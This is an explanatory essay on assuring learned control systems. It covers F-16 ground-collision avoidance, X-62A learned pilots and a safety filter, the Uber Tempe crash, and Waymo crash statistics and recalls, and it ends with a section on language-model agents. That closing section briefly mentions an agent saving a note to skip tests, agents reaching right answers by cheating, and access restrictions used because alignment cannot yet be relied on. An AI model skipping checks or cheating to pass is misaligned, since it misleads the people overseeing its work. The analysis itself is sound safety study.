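Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that flying a working aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities. Since the autumn of 2014, F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a runtime assurance system meant to prevent these crashes. The untrusted controller here is the human pilot, who may misjudge a dive or lose consciousness in a tight turn.

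Auto GCAS uses a digital map of the terrain to keep predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It starts the recovery when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the terrain.

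The height needed for the pull-up plays the role of the stopping distance. In the simplified aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues use, an aircraft that pulls 5g out of a dive at angle *θ* and constant speed *V*, with its wings already level, loses a height of

$$H = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{5-\cos\theta}{4}\right)$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots (206 m/s), that is 142 m from a 30-degree dive and 508 m from a 60-degree dive. A real recovery takes more height, because the aircraft may first have to roll and the pull takes time to build up.

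Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up, and his instructor called over the radio three times. At the third call the system took over, and it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This recovery is hard to attribute to the pilot, although a single rescue is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

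The developers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. If real danger arises once in 100,000 flight hours and false alarms once in 1,000, pilots will experience a hundred false alarms for every rescue.

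Researchers in a 1995 study tested what pilots would accept by having them fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The developers decided that a recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed. In a 60-degree dive at 400 knots, the aircraft loses 267 m of height in 1.5 seconds, and that margin has to cover every error in the map, the sensors and the forecast. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, but it gives less protection.

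The two higher-ranked requirements leave gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If it acted with a faulty navigation system, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded it with controllers trained by machine learning and flew it several times (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). By September 2023, the aircraft had made 21 test flights in the programme, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Air Force Research Laboratory, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough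 in aerospace machine learning*).

The flights ended in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and then had the two aircraft fly at each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between controllers, and they never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a human monitor would have had very little time to react.

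The Washington Times (2024) reported that neither the laboratory nor DARPA said who won. In an earlier simulated contest, a learned controller beat a human pilot all five times, but its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

Twenty-one flights without a takeover are consistent with a takeover being necessary on up to 13% of flights. Even that figure assumes that the flights repeated one test, but the software kept changing. Breaking Defense reported that James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was no pathway yet to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

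*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Keeping a safe distance is much easier when the other aircraft's position is known. The combat flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* page. Their lessons are meant to inform the Air Force's VENOM programme and DARPA's AI Reinforcements, which is intended to study combat between several aircraft with incomplete information.

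Researchers have also worked on replacing the human monitor with an automatic one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a safety filter around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew a related filter, Guardrails, on the real aircraft, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller.

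Guardrails blends two commands instead of switching between them:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulates this turn from the current state, and *h* is the smallest margin to any limit along the way. At the edge of the recoverable set, *h* is zero, so λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If *h* is a time in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup's share of the command is 0.7% with ten seconds of margin and 37% with two. The proof assumes the blend adjusts continuously, so a filter that updates at intervals needs an extra allowance, like the one in the braking rule.

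The tests covered 14 scenarios in five flights, and in many of them the pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it never left its permitted airspace. It exceeded the 4g limit by a fraction of a g because its actuators respond in a more complicated way than the filter's model of them. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. The overshoot is tolerable for a limit on g-forces, and a slightly lower commanded limit would remove it.

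The cautious filter began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, which left the pilot less usable airspace. When the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. A filter that took over more firmly would reduce the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

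Learned controllers have flown the X-62A with human pilots ready to take over, and an automatic filter has supervised a human pilot. These two studies of automatic filters tested a filter with a learned controller only in simulation.

### Where runtime assurance stops working

Runtime assurance works only if a recovery exists. The slow drone in the ACAS Xu study had none, because by the time the system became active, no turn could get it out of the fast intruder's way. A monitor can sometimes prevent such situations by intervening much earlier, but this restricts the vehicle even when there is no danger. If a vehicle's sensor detects obstacles only within 60 m, then under the braking rule with *b* = 6 m/s², the monitor must hold the vehicle to about 26 m/s wherever there might be an obstacle, even if the road is empty.

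Switching between controllers must not create new hazards. Suppose the vehicle can brake at 8 m/s², but the model uses 6. At 30 m/s, the network accelerates until the monitor switches to the backup, which brakes hard. Braking adds about a metre of margin per reading, so after four readings the monitor returns control to the network, which accelerates again. The vehicle never hits the obstacle, but its passengers get several jolts in a few seconds. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the vehicle meets a further condition, such as a much larger margin.

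Two recoveries can also conflict. An aircraft about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace may be able to avoid only one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may cross the airspace boundary. A single monitor that covers both dangers could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

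Each of these problems has at least a partial engineering solution. A harder problem arises when trusted sensors can't measure the danger, for example when a learned vision system is the only part of a vehicle that can detect an obstacle. The braking rule can tolerate a 1 m error in the gap, but if the network misses the obstacle altogether, the monitor has no gap to check and allows full acceleration, so the vehicle crashes even though the monitor is working as designed.

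Collins Aerospace avoided this problem in a taxiing demonstration by estimating the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. Its monitors could then slow or stop the aircraft when a deliberately ill-trained network steered it badly. The monitors could find the centreline without the network, but GPS and inertial sensors would not have detected an obstacle on it, such as a parked fuel truck.

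### Reducing trust or establishing it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two ways to deal with a learned component. In the *dependability perspective*, engineers try to trust the component as little as possible and put simpler guards around it. In the *trustworthiness perspective*, they seek evidence about the component itself, for example by bounding a network's output or measuring its error rate. Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between the two and favour the dependability end.

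Part of their reasoning is about how much testing can prove. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is only about 50%. The target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take around 115,000 years. But if engineers are already 95% confident that a component has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. They can then start with modest targets for the first year of service and use the experience from that year to support the next. They can only have this confidence in a component they understand almost completely, which may include a simple monitor but not a large neural network.

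This argument works for what Bloomfield and Rushby call *assuredly guarded* systems, whose guards contain no AI. A drone that is safe as long as it stays in its assigned airspace is one example, because conventional navigation can detect a violation and conventional guidance can correct it. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by running an automated shuttle bus on its own track so that it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists in traffic.

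In an *unassuredly guarded* system, the guard needs learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are torn between two kinds of guard for such systems. A guard without AI may be possible to assure, but its interventions are crude and perhaps unacceptable. One that uses AI can detect trouble earlier and respond more gently, but nobody can assure it.

Two different perception systems can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some scenes are hard for any system. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both miss the same one only once in 100 million. But if one obstacle in 100,000 is so unusual that both miss it, the combined rate is at least a thousand times higher. Engineers can't establish independence by testing, since that would take about as much data as testing for the low combined failure rate directly.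 *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pursues a related approach, in which the learned and safety-focused parts of a perception system cooperate.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest arranging guards in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when the plant drifts from normal operation, and an assured shutdown system is the last resort. The limitation system contributes little to the safety argument, but it makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer. A learned guard could likewise reduce how often a crude backup has to act. If a network makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours and the learned guard catches 99% of these mistakes, the backup has to act only once in 10,000 hours, and people may tolerate rough braking at that rate. The backup still has to detect danger independently, because if every layer relies on the same perception system, they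 will all miss any obstacle that system misses.

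## Self-driving cars on public roads

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (20 m/s).

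That was early enough to stop. The software could command braking of up to 7 m/s², and by the braking rule a stop from 20 m/s takes 28.6 m. It also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which lengthens the stop to about 42 m. The car covered its last 42 m in roughly 2.2 seconds, so the software had more than three seconds to recognise the danger, but it took 4.4 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
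|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the previous two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
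| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but stopped using those positions whenever the object's classification changed. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, so the software treated the woman as stationary after most of the changes. If a classification lasted, the software could calculate a velocity again, but it combined this with a typical goal for that kind of object. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so it predicted that she would travel along the left lane while she was walking across it.

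The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, that might not have been enough, because it assigned goals only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian from one moment to the next. The strip between the two carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and signs telling pedestrians not to use it.

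When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car could physically brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it needed about 21 m to stop at that rate and had about 22 m left.

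Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

### What learning contributed

The NTSB does not mention training in its description of how the software classified objects, but developers normally train such classifiers on labelled examples, so the changing labels probably came from a learned component. The other failures seem to come from rules that engineers wrote, which discarded the earlier positions, gave pedestrians no goal away from crosswalks, and suppressed braking.

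Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, a simpler guard of the kind that runtime assurance requires. It did so because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

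After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere on the road. It also stopped suppressing braking and left Volvo's system on. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, so the result does not show that the new rules alone would have saved her. Running the simulation with the new rules and the old labels would show how much the rules contributed.

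### Known and unknown scenarios

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the drive. ISO 26262, a long-standing standard for car makers, covers failures such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its specification leaves something out or its sensors or algorithms are not good enough.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether each one is known and whether the system handles it safely.

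| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a marked crosswalk in daylight | A pedestrian hidden between parked cars, if the car passes too fast |
| Unknown | A harmless object that no developer has thought of, which the car avoids anyway | A situation that no developer has thought of, in which the car does something dangerous |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. For known scenarios, engineers can change the design and test the result. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of the hidden pedestrian, in which the specification is insufficient because it omits hidden areas that might contain people. Once engineers have noticed this, they can write a requirement for the car's speed. For example, if someone might step out 15 m ahead, and the car needs half a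 second to react and can brake at 6 m/s², it has to stay below about 39 km/h to stop in time.

Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving, running simulations and monitoring cars in service. Each one they find moves into the known group. An update can also make a safe scenario hazardous by changing how the car handles it.

UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, requires an assurance case for the vehicle. It lists many hazards that developers must either consider or justify leaving out. Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal, once the cars are in service, that an assumption in the assurance case is false. The standard does not set a required number of test miles.

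ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers learned components in road vehicles. Its definition of an AI model requires that human knowledge not completely define how the model reaches its results, which excludes ordinary hand-written rules. The standard leads to requirements on data, which for the hidden pedestrian might include having labelled hidden areas in the training images. However, according to Nolte and colleagues, the standard assumes that developers have already worked out what the whole vehicle must do, and gives no specific method for deriving requirements on the model from this.

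### Estimating what nobody has listed

Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness or a missing lane marking, can combine in about a billion ways. Engineers could sample from these combinations in simulation, but they don't know all the conditions that can occur on a public road, so they can't define the full set to sample from.

They can still estimate how often the unknown will occur. Suppose a fleet records every surprise, meaning a situation its developers had not planned for, and analysts sort the surprises into kinds. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind:

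$$\Pr(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of surprises so far, and *f*₁ is the number of kinds of surprise that have occurred exactly once. The table applies the formula to two imaginary roads. A fleet has driven 10 million miles on each.

| | Ten kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in a million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
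| Surprises so far | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds that occurred exactly once | Almost certainly none | Nearly all of the 100 |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is new | About 0% | Nearly 100% |
| Rate of surprises left, if developers fix each kind when it first occurs | Under 0.01% of the original | 99.9% of the original |

Both roads produce a surprise every 100,000 miles, so the rate alone is not enough to tell them apart. Developers could drive the first road until they had fixed every problem, but fixing a hundred problems on the second hardly helps. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, calls the second pattern a heavy tail and has warned that it limits how safe a car can become through repeated driving and fixing.

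The estimate does not describe the next surprise or predict whether it will hurt anyone. It also depends on how analysts define a kind of surprise. They may conclude that they have seen everything if they count all closed lanes as one kind, but counting each arrangement of cones and signs separately would suggest that new kinds will keep appearing.

### How far a car would have to drive

A developer could ignore kinds of scenario altogether and just count crashes. If a car has fatal crashes independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*⁻ʳⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *r*, the developer needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

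$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Matching that rate takes about 275 million miles without a death.

Uber had far less experience than this in Tempe. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. With no deaths in that distance, Uber could have claimed at most that its death rate was below about 540 per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the human average. Even this figure would have described the car and its operator together, and the software had changed over those miles.

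In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, published much larger figures in *Driving to Safety*. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

| What the developer wants to show with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
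| What the death rate is, to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row assumes no deaths, a result that a car as safe as a human driver would achieve only 5% of the time. The second row allows for deaths. A count of *k* random events has a relative uncertainty of about 1.96/√*k* at 95% confidence, so estimating the death rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

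The third row gives the number of miles needed to distinguish a slightly safer car from a human driver, about 11 billion. Over that distance, human drivers would cause around 124 deaths and the safer car around 99. A count near 99 typically varies by 10 either way, so a gap of 25 is just large enough for the test to confirm the improvement 80% of the time.

For the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the same formula requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish such a rate for software. Aircraft makers have therefore always combined testing with traced requirements, fault models and redundancy. A self-driving car needs less testing because its target is much less strict, but its developers can rely less on these other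 methods for the learned parts.

### Waymo's crash rates

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so developers can measure injury rates sooner. At the human rate RAND used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, developers need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that their cars match human drivers.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that have covered enough miles to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study of 56.7 million driverless miles on ordinary streets, up to January of that year. They compared Waymo's crashes, whoever was at fault, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities, and adjusted the human rates to reflect the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's crashes with a serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent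 (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Its crashes with other vehicles at intersections that caused any reported injury were 96% less frequent (87% to 99%).

A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used liability claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance, and assuming claims are independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Because the two studies count different things, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone, although Waymo took part in both.

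News reports usually give only headline figures. In May 2025, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* cited Waymo data showing 81% fewer crashes that deployed an airbag, 78% fewer that caused injury and 62% fewer that were reported to police. By June 2026, Waymo was claiming 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Without the mileage and the interval, a reader cannot judge whether the change from 85% to 92% is meaningful. Both values lie well inside the interval that Kusano and colleagues reported.

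These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on the same streets, but they show little about deaths. At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, with a 54% chance of causing none.

A car can also have a low average death rate and still handle some situations badly every time. If it meets a situation once in a billion miles and always kills one person, that adds only 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a tenth of the human rate.

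### Recalls

Several such weaknesses, with milder results, appear in recall notices that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These recalls are usually software updates, and the cars often stay on the road.

| Recall | Vehicles | Situation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains and gates across the road | New software |
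| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded lanes on faster roads | Tighter limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving, then new software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes, and police directing traffic | No freeway driving, and new software for police signals |

Some of the situations were known. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions with chains or gates, starting in December 2022, that the regulator had found, and nine more that Waymo disclosed. Waymo had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement. The fault lay either in how the car detected the barrier or in how it responded.

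According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down before driving in, and the flood swept it away. As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank the operational design domain by keeping cars away from places and weather where fast roads might flood. Shrinking the domain is often the quickest fix for a newly discovered hazard, but it works only if the company can tell in advance where the hazard will occur.

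Errors in construction zones proved harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zones or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. By 29 June, every driverless car had new software. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November after further incidents, including three cars that entered construction zones in Burlingame. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

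The seven cars on 18 May also show a weakness in the formula *n* = 3/*r*, which assumes that failures are independent. Every car in a fleet has the same software, so an unusual arrangement of cones that causes one car to fail will probably cause the next one to fail too, whereas human drivers seldom all make the same mistake. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles without trouble and then have several failures in one night.

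Two events in the November reports come closest to situations that nobody had listed. In one, a car tried to pass a police vehicle conducting a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that an officer does this by weaving slowly across all the lanes with lights flashing, to hold traffic back. He had not heard of the practice before moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the first time he encountered it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the other event, in which a car obeyed an officer's hand signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. An engineer might well have listed "officer directing traffic" as a scenario without thinking to add "officer disappears from view halfway through".

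### What an update does to the miles

School buses are a different case because the situation was known and the law stated the requirement. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its red lights and stop sign.

Waymo's cars had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past the flashing lights. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had not caused this problem before the release. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and had updated every car by 17 November, and no collisions occurred.

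Millions of miles with the earlier software could not have revealed this fault, because the update introduced it. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles restarts at zero with every release. Even driving day and night at 25 mph, all 3,067 cars together would have needed about 150 days to cover 275 million miles, and the release that fixed the fault came 77 days after the one that introduced it. A developer that updates this often will never have enough miles on one version to say much about deaths. Kusano and colleagues' study combines many versions, so it measures the record of Waymo's whole operation, including its monitoring and repairs. That record is useful evidence about the next version only if the company keeps working in the same way and no update is much worse than the earlier ones.

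Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show that a change affects only part of the car's behaviour. The school-bus fault shows why this is difficult, because the engineers changed the predictions but the dangerous behaviour came from an existing yielding feature. Replaying recorded drives with the new software can catch such side effects, but only if the recordings include encounters that trigger them.

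The fix may not have been complete. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about a letter documenting 19 occasions in Austin when its cars had passed stopped school buses. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026, after the recall. The Straits Times reported that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had failed, since most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Those later violations may have causes other than the one Waymo repaired. If so, a car can pass a stopped school bus for several reasons, and fixing one does not remove the others.

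### Open environment or artificial intelligence

Nolte and colleagues argue that safety engineers should distinguish two sources of risk. One is the open environment, where developers cannot foresee everything a car will meet. Even a car with entirely hand-written software would face floods, traffic breaks and pedestrians crossing in unexpected places. The other is specific to AI, such as a network whose output changes sharply after a small change in its input, or training data that lacks important cases. Koopman has claimed that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", where the Vee is the traditional process of refining requirements into code and then testing each level against them. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open environment had already caused much of this breakdown.

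The paper proposes analysing the car's behaviour first, without considering how it works inside. Engineers can decide that a car must not hit a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles before anyone chooses between a network and a written rule. They then use the same requirement to analyse broken parts, weak sensors and training data, which avoids doing the work three times under three standards. It is a position paper with a hypothetical example, so it does not show that the approach finds more hazards in practice.

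The Tempe crash supports the argument in one respect, since it involved a design mistake that engineers could also have made in a car without learned components. The hand-written rule for unknown objects treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. A more cautious rule would have assumed that an unknown object near the road might move into it.

The comparison with a car that runs only hand-written software is partly hypothetical, because nobody has written rules that recognise pedestrians reliably. Without learning, the car would probably stay on a closed track or in a motorway lane, where it would meet far fewer unexpected situations. Learning made it possible to drive in the open environment, so in practice a company takes on the risks of both the learned software and the open environment.

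A network may produce a confident answer even when a scene is unlike anything in its training data, and the hand-written rules that use its output will act on that answer. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that uncertainty about the environment makes it harder to judge whether training data is representative. A hand-written program can also fail in a new situation, but engineers can usually trace the failure to a rule and change it without disturbing the others. Retraining a network to correct one failure may also change its behavior in other situations.

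Engineers can test by experiment whether faulty perception caused a particular failure, as Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet. For a self-driving car, they could rerun the failed drive with the correct label and position for every object. If the car still fails, the fault is in the specification or the planning, and a better network will not help. If the failure disappears, better perception would have prevented it.

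Even then, the answer may not identify a single cause. At Tempe, the old rules might have predicted the crossing if the classifier had labeled the woman correctly and consistently. The software might also have predicted it despite the changing labels if it had kept her earlier positions. Either change could have been enough, so blaming the crash on the classifier alone would have left in place the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

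## Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model *agent* is a language model running in a loop. A program sends the model some text, and the model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text for the next round. In the earlier cases, a few known equations described how the vehicle or aircraft moved, but an agent has no such physical system.

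The model's parameters normally stay frozen in use, so they are constants here too. The state is everything else that affects what happens next:

- the *context*, which is the text the model receives at each step
- any notes the agent has saved for later
- the files, programs and online accounts it can change
- other agents that can read or change the same things

Saved notes let an agent with a frozen model change its behaviour over time, as the recurrent flight controller could. Suppose an agent saves the note "the tests in this folder are out of date, ignore them". A week later it reads the note and skips the tests, although the model has not changed. Most models also choose each token partly at random, so the same state can lead to different actions.

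### Why the count is not the main obstacle

The number of possible inputs or states does not by itself make language-model agents hard to analyze. With 100,000 possible tokens, a short context of 1,000 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, far fewer than the roughly 10⁵²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible full-size TaxiNet images. One megabyte of ordinary computer memory has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, and engineers have proved properties of programs that use more memory than that. They could do so because those problems had a structure that agents lack.

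In the braking example, a gap of 79.1 m calls for nearly the same action as one of 79.0 m, so an analyst can treat a whole range of gaps at once. Text has no distance that works like this. "Delete the files we no longer need" and "Delete the files we now need" are almost the same string but have opposite meanings, while a Greek translation of the first sentence shares no words with it and means the same. An analyst can define a distance, such as the number of changed tokens, but nobody has a useful limit on how much the consequences can change within a given distance.

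Exhaustive testing also soon becomes impractical. Changing any one token in a context of 1,000 gives about 100 million variants. A thousand machines, each testing one variant per second, could test them all in 28 hours. Changing any two tokens gives 5 × 10¹⁵ variants, and the same machines would need about 160,000 years. For each variant, the testers would also have to decide whether the agent's action should have changed.

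A language-model agent's environment is harder to model than a runway. If the agent has an internet connection, the function *f* that determines the next state depends on every program, website and person the agent can reach. The programs have exact code, but thousands of organisations own and keep changing that code, and it contains security flaws that its authors haven't found. Each undiscovered flaw allows a state transition that no model includes.

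There is also no complete definition of an unsafe state for a language-model agent. A collision is a gap of zero, but an empty folder may be either what its owner wanted or a disaster. Engineers can write precise partial definitions that an operating system can enforce, such as "no file outside this folder changes", but they can't list every unsafe state. With TaxiNet, they couldn't fully specify the inputs, but they could measure whether an estimate was correct. For an agent told to "sort out the accounts", they can't fully specify either the inputs or the correct result.

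### What developers do instead

Developers can't enumerate an agent's behaviours, so they test it on a sample of tasks, which can miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It concluded that tests are most useful when they match real use in the kind of task and the length of the run.

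A longer run is more likely to cause harm, even if each action is as safe as the last. Suppose every action has a one in 10,000 chance of doing harm. A test of 20 actions then has a 0.2% chance of causing harm, while a run of 5,000 actions has a 39% chance. Real agents may do worse, because an agent that is stuck may try riskier actions as it goes on.

Developers have success rates on chosen tasks instead of error bounds. If a thermometer's error is at most 0.5 °C, an engineer can calculate how that error affects the control loop and the room's temperature. A success rate of 95% can't be used this way, because it doesn't limit the damage in the other 5%. Stopping to report a problem and deleting a database each count as one failure. Successes can also mislead if the agent reached the right answer by cheating.

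Developers restrict the agent's tools and access instead of proving a safety property of its behaviour. For example, they might give it only copies of files and block payments and network access. If the restrictions work, the original files are safe whatever the model outputs. This guarantee is the closest thing an agent has to an invariant, and like runtime assurance, it requires no analysis of the learned component.

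OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on such restrictions during training because it cannot yet fully rely on *alignment*, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. But an agent needs access to do useful work. Its access widens as it moves from training to use by staff and then by customers, and alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important. Restricting access, the method that comes closest to a proof, therefore mainly covers training, when the model can do least.

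### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The test treated each agent as a separate system with its own target and score.

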